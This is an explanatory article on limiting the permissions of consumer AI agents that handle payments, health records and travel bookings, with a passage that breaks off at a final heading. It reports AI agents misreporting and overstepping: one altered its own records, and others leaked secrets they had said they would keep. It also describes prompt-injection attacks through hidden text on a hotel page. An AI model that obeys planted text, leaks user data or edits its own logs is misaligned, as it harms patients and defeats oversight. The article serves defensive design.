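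### Which actions deserve a request

Asking the user to approve an action is worthwhile if *p* × *L* × *c* > *a*. Here, *p* is the probability that the action is bad, *L* is the unrecoverable loss it would cause, *c* is the chance that the user would stop it if asked, and *a* is the burden of asking, including the attention it takes from later requests.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that *c* is 72% and *a* is $1. Booking a refundable room at a hotel the patient has already chosen might have a 2% chance of being wrong and cost $20 to correct. Asking first would save about $0.29 on average, which is less than *a*, so it isn't worth it. If a $500 gift card from an unknown seller has a 20% chance of being unwanted, asking would save $72 on average.

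The agent should therefore ask the user before four kinds of action. An irreversible action has a high *L* because it can't be remedied later. Disclosing health data has a high *L* for the same reason. An unusually large payment also has a high *L*, and it may be a mistake. A payment to a new payee has a higher *p* because a thief usually needs to send the money somewhere the user has never paid.

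For the hospital trip, the agent could ask as follows:

| Action | Ask the patient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the dates, the $600 budget and the choice of airlines and hotels | Yes, once | The patient can spot the wrong week and approves the new payees here |
| Open a chosen hotel's page | No | It happens often and rarely causes a loss by itself |
| Book a refundable $240 room at a chosen hotel | No | It fits the plan and the patient can cancel |
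| Buy a non-refundable $310 flight | Yes | The patient can't undo it |
| Buy a $500 gift card | Yes, unless a rule blocks it | The payee is new and the payment is large |
| Email the appointment letter | Yes, unless a rule blocks it | It discloses health data |

An ordinary trip would then need two requests, and a third would suggest that something unusual had happened. If an action breaks a fixed rule, the software should refuse it without asking, because an inattentive patient might approve it. The software also has to add up payments over time. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could avoid the limit on large payments by buying ten $50 gift cards.

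### An experiment with real accounts

Researchers could use Anthropic's method to test these choices on the people who will use consumer agents. They would recruit users who agree to occasional tests and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would approve every payment, booking and message, the second would approve only the four kinds of action above, and the third would rely on a second model alone. Half the users in each of the first two groups would see approval screens written by the agent, and the other half would see screens built by trusted software.

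Over several months, the researchers would plant a bad action in each user's normal activity, such as a changed payee, a hotel in the wrong week or an email with a medical letter attached. The software would never carry it out. The researchers would mainly measure the share of planted actions that each system stopped, weighting each action by the harm it would have done. They would include actions that never produced a request. They would also record wrongful refusals and the time users spent on approvals.

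A test that plants one bad action per user would need about 390 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 60% one. The companies that sell agents already have millions of users, so finding enough participants would be easier than getting a company to let outsiders run the test and publish the results.

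## Do permissions built for payments suit health records and travel?

A $600 limit tells the patient, before the trip starts, the most it can cost them. They can't set a similar limit on the harm if the agent sends their diagnosis to an employer, or books a flight that lands after their operation was due to begin. Payments, health records and travel differ in several ways that matter for permissions:

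| | Payments | Health records | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the harm be reversed? | Often, because banks and shops can refund money | Not once someone has read the diagnosis | Partly, because many bookings allow cancellation, but a missed operation may take months to rearrange |
| Can a number cap it? | Yes, an amount | Hardly at all for one patient, though it can limit bulk copying | It can cap the cost but not the effect of arriving late |
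| Who else is affected? | Anyone who shares the account | Relatives, through family history and genetic results | Companions on the booking, and the surgical team that is waiting |
| What permission standard exists? | Payment mandates, such as AP2's | SMART on FHIR | None in general use for passengers' agents |

The claim that a spending limit has no counterpart outside payments is mostly right, but the reasons differ for a disclosed diagnosis and a missed operation. Software can easily count the records an agent releases, but the count is a poor measure of the harm, since releasing a hundred normal blood-pressure readings may matter less than releasing one positive HIV test. A better limit would specify which fields the agent may release and who may receive them.

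A patient can miss an operation because the agent failed to book a flight. Limits on the agent's actions don't prevent this, because an agent that books nothing stays within all of them. The patient needs a deadline instead, such as "warn me if there is no confirmed flight by 25 November", which ordinary software outside the model can enforce with a timer.

### What a health scope can express

Many hospitals store or exchange records in a format called FHIR, which divides a record into types such as appointments, medications and observations. SMART on FHIR adds permissions to it, using the OAuth exchange described earlier for the hospital portal. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the specification from the standards body that maintains both, gives an example of a scope for laboratory results:

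`patient/Observation.rs?category=…|laboratory`

- `patient/` restricts the app to one patient's data.
- `Observation` is the type of record, which covers measurements and test results.
- `.rs` allows the app to read and search. The letters `c`, `u` and `d` would let it create, update and delete.
- `?category=…|laboratory` excludes observations that aren't laboratory results. The dots replace a web address that identifies the list of categories.

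SMART offers no finer control than a filter like this. The specification lets apps filter by other properties, but HL7 still considers the more complex filters experimental, including one that would select only results on a list of diabetes codes. A US federal rule requires support for filtered scopes on conditions and observations, according to HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*. A hospital may therefore offer no filter for appointments.

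Even a well-chosen filter can release more than the patient expects. HL7 warns app developers that if a record has two categories, a scope for either one releases it.

Scopes also give access to whole records rather than selected fields. For the hospital trip, the agent could request `patient/Appointment.rs`, but this would cover every appointment. FHIR's appointment record also has fields for the medical specialty and the reason for the visit, so an agent that needs only a date and an address could learn that the patient is seeing an oncologist. An enforcement point has to remove those fields before the agent receives the record.

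The broadest scopes use a wildcard. `patient/*.rs` covers everything the hospital makes available about the patient, including anything it adds later, such as genetic data. A server can also grant a different scope from the one an app requested. In one of HL7's examples, an app asks for access to allergies and receives read access to the whole record. An agent's software should compare the granted scope with the requested one and discard the excess, since agents tend to use spare access.

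### What the law stops covering

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. Its protections end when a patient has their records sent to an app outside that group, according to HHS, the federal health department. A hospital that sends the records isn't liable under HIPAA for what the app does with them. It generally can't refuse to send them, even if it knows the app stores data unencrypted.

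Unlike Amazon or a bank, the hospital thus has little power to turn away an agent that requests copies of a patient's records. Patients have a dependable right to use the software they choose, but they also bear most of the risk of choosing badly. The right covers only copies of records, so it doesn't oblige the hospital to let an agent book or cancel an appointment.

Other rules apply to the app. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further by letting residents sue and requiring a company that receives a deletion request to pass it on to others with whom it shared the data. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that some of the data ChatGPT's health feature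 collects may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

For patients elsewhere in the country, much depends on the company's own policy. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this point in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026), noting that the United States has no general privacy law.

### How AI products separate and delete health data

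Company policies can change quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space whose information would never flow into a user's other chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version for US users in July. According to the help page *Health in ChatGPT*, this version can use connected records in any conversation when they are relevant and the user's settings allow it, for example to find a restaurant that suits an allergy.

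That is a sensible use, and any travel agent would want the same information. But OpenAI removed a barrier that it had presented as a main protection six months earlier, though it kept chats and files from the first version in a separate project with their old restrictions.

OpenAI also changed its policy on training. On its help page, it had promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. Under the privacy notice of 19 November, it still won't train on the synced records, but it may train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings.

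Microsoft's Copilot Health separates health data more strictly than ChatGPT does. *About Copilot Health* states that health conversations stay apart from the user's other Copilot chats and that Microsoft doesn't train AI on them. Copilot reads connected records during a conversation without storing them, whereas ChatGPT keeps a synced copy.

Disconnecting a hospital from ChatGPT deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already quoted in a chat remains until the user deletes that chat. Past Copilot conversations can also still contain details from a disconnected record, and Copilot keeps health conversations for 18 months by default. However, Copilot has one button that deletes the conversations, the health profile and the connections together, which seems closer to what most people mean by "delete my health data".

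Anthropic's Claude can fetch the relevant parts of a health record for each question through the company HealthEx, according to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare* (2026). Anthropic's directory lists nine tools for this connection, including separate tools for medications, allergies and laboratory results. An enforcement point could easily allow one and block the rest. But no tool covers only appointments, so an agent that needed the hospital date would probably have to use the general search.

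At present these products mostly answer questions, which limits what they can do with a diagnosis. OpenAI plans to bring the health feature to its Dots but had not given a date by mid-November, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, a Dot could pass a record on. ChatGPT already runs extra checks, and may ask the user to confirm, before it takes an action in another connected service that could disclose health information.

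### Records obtained under a false purpose

A requester can also obtain a record without the patient's consent. US hospitals exchange records through national frameworks, including TEFCA and Carequality, so that a doctor can see what happened at another hospital. The requester states a purpose, and if the purpose is treatment, HIPAA doesn't require the patient's authorisation.

In January 2026, the records company Epic and several health-care organisations sued Health Gorilla, which runs a network connected to these frameworks, and some of its clients. They allege that the defendants obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by falsely claiming to treat them, then marketed the data to lawyers looking for clients. According to MedCity News' *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier* (2026), the complaint describes fictitious providers and junk entries added to medical records to make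 the care look real. Health Gorilla denies the allegations and calls the suit an attack on the exchange of health data.

One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in March that it had misrepresented its services. It had planned to monitor patients with chronic conditions, but it only ever requested and summarised records for law firms. It agreed to stop using the frameworks and delete the data. Health Gorilla responded that GuardDog had never told it about any use other than treatment.

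Epic later dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, which it had accused of taking more than 100,000 records. SelfRx's founder testified that the company had asked for only 21 patients' records and received fewer than 100, Healthcare Dive reports. He said he didn't know who had taken the rest. If he is right, someone else requested them in his company's name.

The law firm King & Spalding explains that network operators such as Health Gorilla vet requests, rather than the frameworks themselves. Whatever the court decides about Health Gorilla, GuardDog's admission shows that a false statement of purpose could get through this system. A signature from each requester would help establish who was asking, but it couldn't prove that they were treating anyone. An AI agent that states "treatment" or "travel booking" as its purpose gives a hospital no better evidence. The hospital could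 look for a matching appointment or referral instead.

A cap on the number of records would also have helped here. A company with 21 patients has no obvious reason to request 100,000 records, and a network could have stopped it after a few dozen. A cap can limit how many people's records an intruder takes, though it does little to protect any one person.

### Reading a record and acting on it

Suppose the hospital offers the patient an earlier appointment, and the patient wants the agent to accept it and refill a prescription before they leave. Both tasks require the agent to do more than read records, and permission to read an appointment shouldn't include permission to move it.

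SMART separates permission to read records from permission to add them. An app with `patient/Observation.c` can add a blood-pressure reading without being able to read earlier ones. But the same scope also lets the app add any other kind of observation. The hospital's own rules may still block a change that the scope allows.

Consumer AI products can mostly read health records but not change them. ChatGPT can't edit a provider's records, and the tools in Claude's HealthEx connection only fetch or search. This protects the record, but an agent that has to move an appointment would need to log in to the hospital's website as the patient, which usually gives it far more access than a scope limited to appointments would.

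A regulator could instead grant an AI system more authority in stages. Suppose, as an illustration, that a state let one issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians' supervision could loosen as the number of patients grew:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
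2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Only the supervision would change between stages. The list of treatments would stay short, so a mistake in the later stages would still involve an acne cream. Utah already lets an AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Those renewals carry a wider range of risks than acne cream, but each is for a medication the patient has already been prescribed.

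The number of patients in each stage limits how low an error rate it can establish. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would make none in 100 patients about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne cream but would be much too high for cancelling operations. The calculation also assumes that physicians notice the errors, which they may not if they come to approve most prescriptions without much thought.

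The patient's agent could reasonably start with refill requests, since a pharmacist still checks them. Cancelling the operation should require the patient's approval however well the agent has performed, because the harm from one mistake could outweigh all the time the agent saves.

### What a travel booking needs

The airline needs the patient's name as it appears on their identity document, date of birth, travel dates, contact details and payment. For an international flight, it normally also needs their nationality and their passport's number and expiry date. The hotel usually needs only a name, dates and a card at the time of booking. A taxi app needs the patient's location only around the time of the ride.

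Some bookings are easy to undo. Many hotel rates allow free cancellation until a day or two before arrival. US rules require airlines to offer either free cancellation within 24 hours of booking or a free 24-hour hold on the fare, for tickets bought directly at least a week before departure. The patient's $310 ticket, bought on 20 November for 2 December, would qualify. If the airline offers cancellation, the agent could buy the ticket and immediately send the patient the details, which weakens the case for asking first. But the patient would have to read the message within 24 hours, and a replacement flight might cost more.

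Travel has no widely used equivalent of SMART. The airline industry's New Distribution Capability standardises the messages that travel sellers use to find and order tickets. It was designed for airlines and sellers, and doesn't give passengers a common set of scopes such as "change my seat but don't cancel my flight". Travel companies that operate inside WeChat follow its rules, but those rules don't apply on an airline's own website.

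Many airlines let anyone who has a passenger's surname and six-character booking reference open the booking, and often change or cancel it. The reference works like an access token that has no scopes and lasts until the trip is over. The passenger can't easily revoke the access of an agent that has seen it, and anyone who receives an email containing the itinerary gets the same access.

A payment mandate doesn't stop an agent from cancelling a patient's flight without permission, because cancelling requires no new payment. Airlines and hotels would need a shared set of permissions for searching, holding, buying, changing and cancelling, each tied to a named traveller and a range of travel dates. The detailed OAuth requests that banks can use for a single payment could include these permissions, but airlines and hotels would first have to agree on what each one means.

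### Revealing one attribute at a time

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as a driving licence. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents one by the end of 2026. Its most useful feature for agents is selective disclosure, which lets a hotel confirm that a guest is over 18 without seeing their name, address or exact date of birth.

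One common method works as follows:

1. The government office that issues the document picks a random number *r* for each attribute and computes a hash, *h* = H(*r*, name of attribute, value).
2. It signs the list of hashes, together with a public key from the patient's phone.
3. The hotel asks for proof of age. If the patient agrees, the wallet sends the signed list, plus the random number and value for "over 18" only.
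4. The hotel computes the hash for that attribute and checks that it is on the signed list. The phone signs a fresh message from the hotel to prove that the document belongs to it.

The random numbers stop the hotel from guessing the other attributes. Without them, it could hash each of the roughly 36,500 possible dates of birth in the past century and see which one matched.

Two hotels could still recognise the same signed list and link the patient's visits. Issuers can reduce this risk by giving the wallet a batch of copies with different random numbers and keys, and having it use each copy once. A wallet can't reduce what the airline legally needs, so the patient would still have to reveal their name and, for an international flight, their passport details. But the wallet could send these to the airline without sharing them with the agent.

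The same method could fix SMART's problem with whole records. If the hospital issued the appointment as a signed document, with the date, address, specialty and reason as separate attributes, the patient could give the agent only the date and address. Hospitals would have to issue such documents, but the cryptography wouldn't have to change.

### What carries over and what must differ

Most of the permission mechanisms work in all three domains: expiring tokens that the user can revoke, separate permissions for reading and acting, and an enforcement point that checks each action. An agent can start using new authority under close supervision wherever its mistakes would be small enough to learn from.

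Payments, health records and travel need different limits. Permission to make a payment needs to specify a payee and a maximum amount. Permission to share a health record needs a list of fields and permitted recipients, with approval before the agent releases anything. Permission to make a booking needs a named traveller, travel dates and a deadline, and often a cancellation period in which the patient can correct a mistake. Cancelling a booking needs separate permission, even when cancellation is free.

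The three domains also need different responses when it is unclear whether the software should act. Refusing a doubtful payment or disclosure is usually safer, since the patient can approve it later. But refusing to book the last flight that would get them to an operation on time could cause the harm the permissions were meant to prevent. In that case, the software should contact the patient while seats are still available and, if they don't answer, someone they named in advance.

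## Can separate permissions stop harm that combines services?

An agent can stay within its payment, health and travel permissions and still do harm by combining them. Suppose the patient wants to ask the hotel for a late check-in. The rules for the trip banned free-text messages, so the patient relaxes them to let the agent use the message box on the hotel's website. The page contains a hidden request for a copy of any medical letter. The agent reads the letter, which its health permission allows, and pastes it into the box, which its travel permission allows.

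Payments that each stay within a limit can add up in the same way, as with the two sub-agents that each had a $600 budget.

Some facts are harmless separately but can cause harm when combined. An airline needs the patient's travel dates, and a grocery service needs their home address. Anyone who has both knows that the home may be empty from 2 to 4 December. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) found that even a log of an agent's legitimate tool calls can reveal facts about the user that weren't mentioned in the task.

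This kind of harm can happen without an attacker. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 was writing the description of a brunch and copied in most of the user's to-do list, including a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies secrets that no single source contains. In its example, an agent preparing an expense report for the user's manager finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. The agent then tells the manager in the report that the user may be looking for another job.

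They wrote 1,000 such cases and tested six models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the secret in 88.6%. Because the cases are artificial, the 88.6% figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Every tool result needed for a task also contained a fragment of the secret, so removing a tool to prevent the leak would have made the task impossible. Prompting the models to protect privacy helped little.

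### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three features of an agent that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

The patient's agent has all three. The letter is private, a stranger wrote the hotel's page, and the message box lets the agent send text out. Without the message box, the agent could still send the letter out through web addresses.

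One tool can supply the whole combination. Willison gives the example of a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read both private code and public comments that anyone can write, and could then publish changes. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

Removing any one of the three abilities would stop the theft, but the agent needs limited use of all three to arrange the hospital trip. It has to get the date from the letter, read the price on the hotel's page and send the hotel a booking. A designer therefore has to keep the full letter away from the part of the system that reads the page and writes to the hotel. This separation would not prevent overspending or the brunch mistake, since neither depends on an outsider stealing data.

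### What a check on each action misses

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the September 2026 review, compared ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. One requirement was to limit what an agent can accumulate over a whole task. Eight of the ten families did nothing to meet it, and the other two met it only partially.

The review gives several reasons. A check on one call doesn't account for what earlier calls revealed or how much information the task justifies. Database designers have long known that a series of individually harmless queries can expose a protected record, but their remedies, such as adding random noise to answers, suit statistical questions about a fixed set of data, while an agent combines emails, calendars and web pages in ordinary language. Limiting what someone can infer is also harder than limiting what they can open, because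 software can track which sources went into a message without detecting what the message reveals.

The ratings cover only the 89 sources the review selected, so a solution may exist outside them. The requirement also concerns information, which is much harder to add up than money. The review rates accumulation as low-risk in its travel example, an $847 flight, because the example involves a single payment, but the hospital trip involves at least two payments and a medical letter.

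### Running totals

To cap total spending, one ledger outside the agents has to cover every service:

1. The patient sets a $600 budget for the trip.
2. Before each payment, the enforcement point asks the ledger to reserve the amount.
3. The ledger refuses if the new amount plus everything already spent or reserved exceeds $600.
4. If the payment fails or the seller refunds it, the ledger releases the money.

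The flight and hotel would leave $50. The ledger would allow a $40 taxi and block a second one, even if the taxi app's own limit permitted $40 a ride. Reserving the money first stops two agents from spending the same $50. The ledger has to cover every route to the patient's money, including any card the hotel has on file. It should also prompt the patient before blocking the taxi home from the hospital.

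Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that their enforcement software could easily be extended to check a whole history of actions. Similar software could record which facts each company has received, and ask the patient before one company gets both the travel dates and the home address.

However, someone has to list the dangerous combinations in advance. With 50 kinds of data, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Qiao and colleagues' cases combined up to five sources. A ledger also can't detect two companies exchanging data with each other.

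### Labels that follow the letter

Information-flow control deals more directly with the message box. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, which they built at Microsoft, labels data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. For the letter, it could work like this:

1. The agent reads the letter. Its label permits two readers, the patient and the hospital.
2. The agent opens the hotel's page. Anyone may read the page, but its label says "untrusted".
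3. The software gives whatever the model writes next the stricter part of each label. Only the patient and the hospital may read it, and it is untrusted.
4. The agent tries to send a message to the hotel. The hotel isn't a permitted reader, so the software refuses.

The model can't remove the label, however persuasive the hidden text is. But the agent now can't book a room either, because the date came from the letter. This spread of restrictions is called label creep, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also discusses.

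FIDES reduces label creep by storing the letter where the main model can refer to it but not read it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and answers in a restricted format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The policy can release that answer because it carries little information. For example, a choice among the 31 days of December carries at most log₂ 31, or about 5 bits.

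Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but they reclassified these after inspection.

FIDES made the agent less useful. When nobody was attacking, the ordinary agent completed 70% of travel tasks and 98.8% of banking tasks, compared with 41% and 52.5% with FIDES. Some of the banking failures were intentional, because the task was to follow instructions in an untrusted file. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, so FIDES would probably reduce task completion less with current ones. The tests left out restricted-format answers, so they don't show how well an agent would manage with only a date from the letter.

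FIDES also doesn't stop an agent from revealing a secret through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in 784 of these (56.7%) it revealed the secret anyway. Claude, for example, noted that it would not tell a new site the user's subscription plan, then opened that site's guide to the Plus plan. An agent that searches a hotel site for rooms beside a cancer clinic also reveals private information without sending a message.

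### Deciding who may know what

Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, offers a way to decide who belongs on each label. Under the theory, information should flow only in ways that follow the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes.

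*AirGapAgent* (2024) gives the example of a restaurant-booking agent that may mention the user's allergy but not their other health conditions. What an agent may share also depends on the recipient's current role. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes cases in which someone has a right to information in one setting but not another. For instance, a nurse may read a patient's diagnosis on the ward, but not while working a second job at a hotel's front desk.

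Models often misjudge these norms. In *CI-Work* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, models broke them in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents recognised passwords as sensitive but did worse when sensitivity depended on the setting.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tried enforcing the norms outside the assistant in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. One filter removes detail from the user's data before it reaches the assistant, so a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area". The other side's messages can't influence this filter because it never receives them. Another filter replaces a hotel's name with a code like "hotel_3" and turns incoming messages into fixed fields, such as a price and a room type, so a hotel can't hide an instruction in a field that accepts only a number.

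The filters were tested on the benchmark from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), where an outside company's agent asks for private information and gives a plausible reason. In the travel tests, these requests succeeded against GPT-5 88.5% of the time without the filters and 7.8% with both. The rate was 29.3% with only the filter that removes detail and 20.7% with only the one that uses fixed fields.

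Ratings of GPT-5's travel plans rose slightly, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant material to process. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans became a little less complete. The two research teams overlap, and they derived the filters' rules partly from examples in the same benchmark, so new kinds of request might succeed more often. This filter also relies on a language model to set how much detail to remove, which makes it less certain than a fixed label.

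### One agent for health and another for travel

A simpler design gives each domain its own agent. *Maris* (2025) describes a travel system along these lines, in which flight and hotel agents get only the data their own tasks need. For the hospital trip:

1. A health agent reads the letter. It can't open outside websites or send messages.
2. It fills in a form with two fields, a date and a city. Ordinary software checks that the first is a real date and that the second is on a list of cities.
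3. The patient confirms "3 December" and the city.
4. A travel agent starts in a new workspace with those two facts, the patient's travel preferences and the two payment mandates. It has no access to the hospital portal, the patient's email or the letter.
5. It books the trip and returns the confirmed times in another fixed form, so no text from the hotel reaches the health agent.

If the hotel's page hijacks the travel agent, the damage compares as follows with a single agent that has no labels but uses the same mandates:

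| What the attacker could reach | Single agent | Separate travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment letter | All of it, including the diagnosis | The date and city |
| Other medical records | Everything the hospital permission covers | Nothing |
| When the patient's home may be empty | Travel dates and home address | Travel dates only |
| Name, date of birth and contact details | Yes | Yes, unless a wallet sends them straight to the airline |
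| Money | Up to $600, paid to the chosen airlines and hotels | The same |
| Existing bookings | Could cancel them | The same |

Separate permissions therefore protect the letter but not the budget, which still depends on the mandates and the ledger. The city can also suggest cancer treatment if its hospital is known mainly for that.

The form limits what a hijacked health agent could pass on. With 365 dates and 300 cities, it can carry 109,500 different messages, or about 17 bits. In principle, the agent could still use a false date and city to encode any of the more than 70,000 codes in the American list of diagnoses. The patient would probably notice being sent to the wrong city, which is a good reason to have them confirm the form.

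A form is much safer than a summary in the health agent's own words. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that agents that delegate work typically pass on the whole conversation, even when the subtask needs only a small part of it. When they do this, using separate agents does little to keep information separate.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) shows that an outsider can also question several agents and combine their answers. If the patient asks a grocery agent to pause deliveries from 2 to 4 December, that agent has both the home address and the trip dates, even though the travel agent never had the address.

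### Shared memory

Two agents that share a memory aren't really separate. Suppose the patient tells the health agent about their chemotherapy, and the system saves this to personalise later conversations. The travel agent could read it and ask the hotel for a fridge for the patient's medicine. The travel agent could also save an instruction from the hotel's page, and the health agent could follow it a week later with the patient's records open. The lethal trifecta would then form over several conversations, even if no single conversation contained all three parts.

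OpenAI first kept ChatGPT's health chats, and the memories from them, separate from other chats. OpenAI says a conversation that uses health data can now create memories that personalise future chats, although ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the synced records. Users who want the old separation can set up a project with its own memory.

Deleting the conversation may not undo the leak, because OpenAI warns that a saved memory can remain after the chat that produced it is deleted. A safer system would give each memory the label of the conversation it came from, so that an agent booking travel could read "prefers aisle seats" but not "is having chemotherapy". It would also mark anything learned from a web page as untrusted.

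### Separate agents or one labelled agent?

Separating permissions makes the patient's trip harder to arrange. A travel agent that knows only the city might book a cheap room an hour from the hospital, or one up three flights of stairs. The form could add a district and a yes-or-no answer about step-free access, but each extra field would give the travel agent more information about the patient. If the hospital moves the appointment, someone has to start the handover again.

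A single labelled agent could use the hospital's exact address to compare hotels without sending it to any of them, and could detect that a new appointment time clashes with the flight. But its safety depends on correct labels for every tool, file and memory, whereas a patient can check a two-field form at a glance.

Researchers could choose between the designs by testing both with the same model, errands and budget. A third group would use separate agents with labels inside each one. The errands should last several weeks and include changes of plan, because harm can build up over time. *PrivacyFlow* points out that benchmarks using live environments have covered only one task per episode. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which runs multi-step tasks across several applications, might be a good starting point.

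The attackers in such a test should know which design they face and be able to write to hotel pages, emails and anything else the agents read. The researchers would count completed errands, total spending, requests for the patient's approval, and secrets revealed through messages, clicks, searches and memory. *PrivacyFlow* cites an earlier study of shopping agents, SPILLage, which found that oversharing through actions such as clicks was five times as common as oversharing in text.

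The result will probably depend on how many errands need more information than a short form can hold. If separate agents complete nearly as many errands and reveal less, their simplicity should make them the better choice. If they often fail because they lack one medical detail, a labelled agent is worth the extra work. Until someone runs the test, separation seems the better default for health records, because a patient can change a badly located hotel booking but can't make a disclosed diagnosis private again.

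## Can records and revocation limit the damage afterwards?

Suppose the agent has bought the $500 gift card and emailed the appointment letter to a stranger despite all these limits. The patient now has to rely on the audit trail to find out what happened, on revocation to stop the agent from doing more, and mostly on payment law to try to get the money back.

### What an audit trail must contain

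A bank statement would list $500 paid to a gift card seller, but it wouldn't explain why the agent paid it. For that, the audit trail needs five things:

| What to record | For the gift card | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The patient | Whose account the agent was using |
| The authority relied on | A signed mandate, an access token or a saved login | Whether the patient had allowed this kind of payment |
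| The content that prompted the action | The hotel's page, exactly as the agent received it | Whether someone hijacked the agent |
| The exact request | The payee, the amount and the time | What the agent tried to do |
| The result | Paid, with the seller's receipt number | Whether the request took effect |

The content that prompted the purchase is the hardest thing to record. The software needs its own copy of the page, because the hotel could delete the hidden text later. There is also no certain way to tell which of the many things the model had read led to the purchase, so the software has to keep all of them or a reference to each. The model's explanation is weaker evidence, since the text that caused the purchase could also have influenced the explanation.

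### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence against it. An attacker could use hidden text to make a hijacked agent do this, and Anthropic's case studies of misaligned agents include one in which an agent altered records with no outsider involved. It is better for the enforcement point to write the log, because every request already passes through it.

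The company that stores the log might also want to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation for the next one, using a hash function H:

| Entry | Action | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the appointment letter | *h*₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Pay a gift card seller $500 | *h*₂ = H(entry 2, *h*₁) |
| 3 | Email the letter to a stranger | *h*₃ = H(entry 3, *h*₂) |

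Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "pay the hotel $240". An auditor who recalculates its hash gets a different value from the stored *h*₂. If the forger replaces *h*₂ as well, the recalculated hash for entry 3 no longer matches *h*₃.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate *h*₃ too, and the chain will then look valid. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain of two entries. To catch either change, someone else has to hold a copy of *h*₃, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to the patient's phone or another company. Even then, a hash chain can't show that an entry was false from the start or that an action was never recorded.

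### One draft design

*Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026) combines a log of this kind with permissions and revocation. An authorization server registers each agent, asks the user for consent, issues signed tokens and keeps a hash-chained log. Services can check a token's signature themselves or ask the server whether the token is still valid.

DAAP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is not a standard, and this version expired on 3 September 2026. Kumar works at Grantex, which built the reference server. The server passes about 362 automated tests, which is evidence that the design can run but not that hospitals or airlines will adopt it.

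Each DAAP log entry records the user, the agent, its developer, the grant of permission, the action, the time and whether the action succeeded, failed or was blocked. A free-form field can hold details such as the amount and the merchant. DAAP has no field for the content that prompted the action, so a complete record of the gift card purchase could leave out the hotel's page.

The record of authority can mislead too. DAAP lets a developer write rules that approve some requests without showing the user a consent screen. An entry that refers to such a grant proves that the developer's rule allowed it, not that the patient agreed to it. The draft also doesn't specify who may write entries. If the agent's own software reports what it did, the chain will protect false reports as well as true ones.

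### A log that reveals a diagnosis

A thief who steals the audit trail of the hospital trip gets the appointment letter without having to break into the hospital.

Tamper evidence makes this harder to fix. DAAP forbids any function for changing or deleting log entries, and the log must stay available after the patient revokes the grant, for as long as the operator's legal obligations require. That is sensible for a disputed payment but much less so for a diagnosis, which the patient may reasonably want deleted.

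The operator can avoid this by keeping sensitive content outside the chain. The software encrypts the letter under its own key and stores it separately. It then combines the letter with a random number and puts only a hash of the two in the log. If the patient asks for deletion, the software destroys the key and the random number. The chain still passes verification, but nobody can read the letter or test guesses about its contents against the hash. The log entry would still name the hospital, so the operator also has to restrict who can read the log and record each time someone reads it.

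### Anthropic's October report

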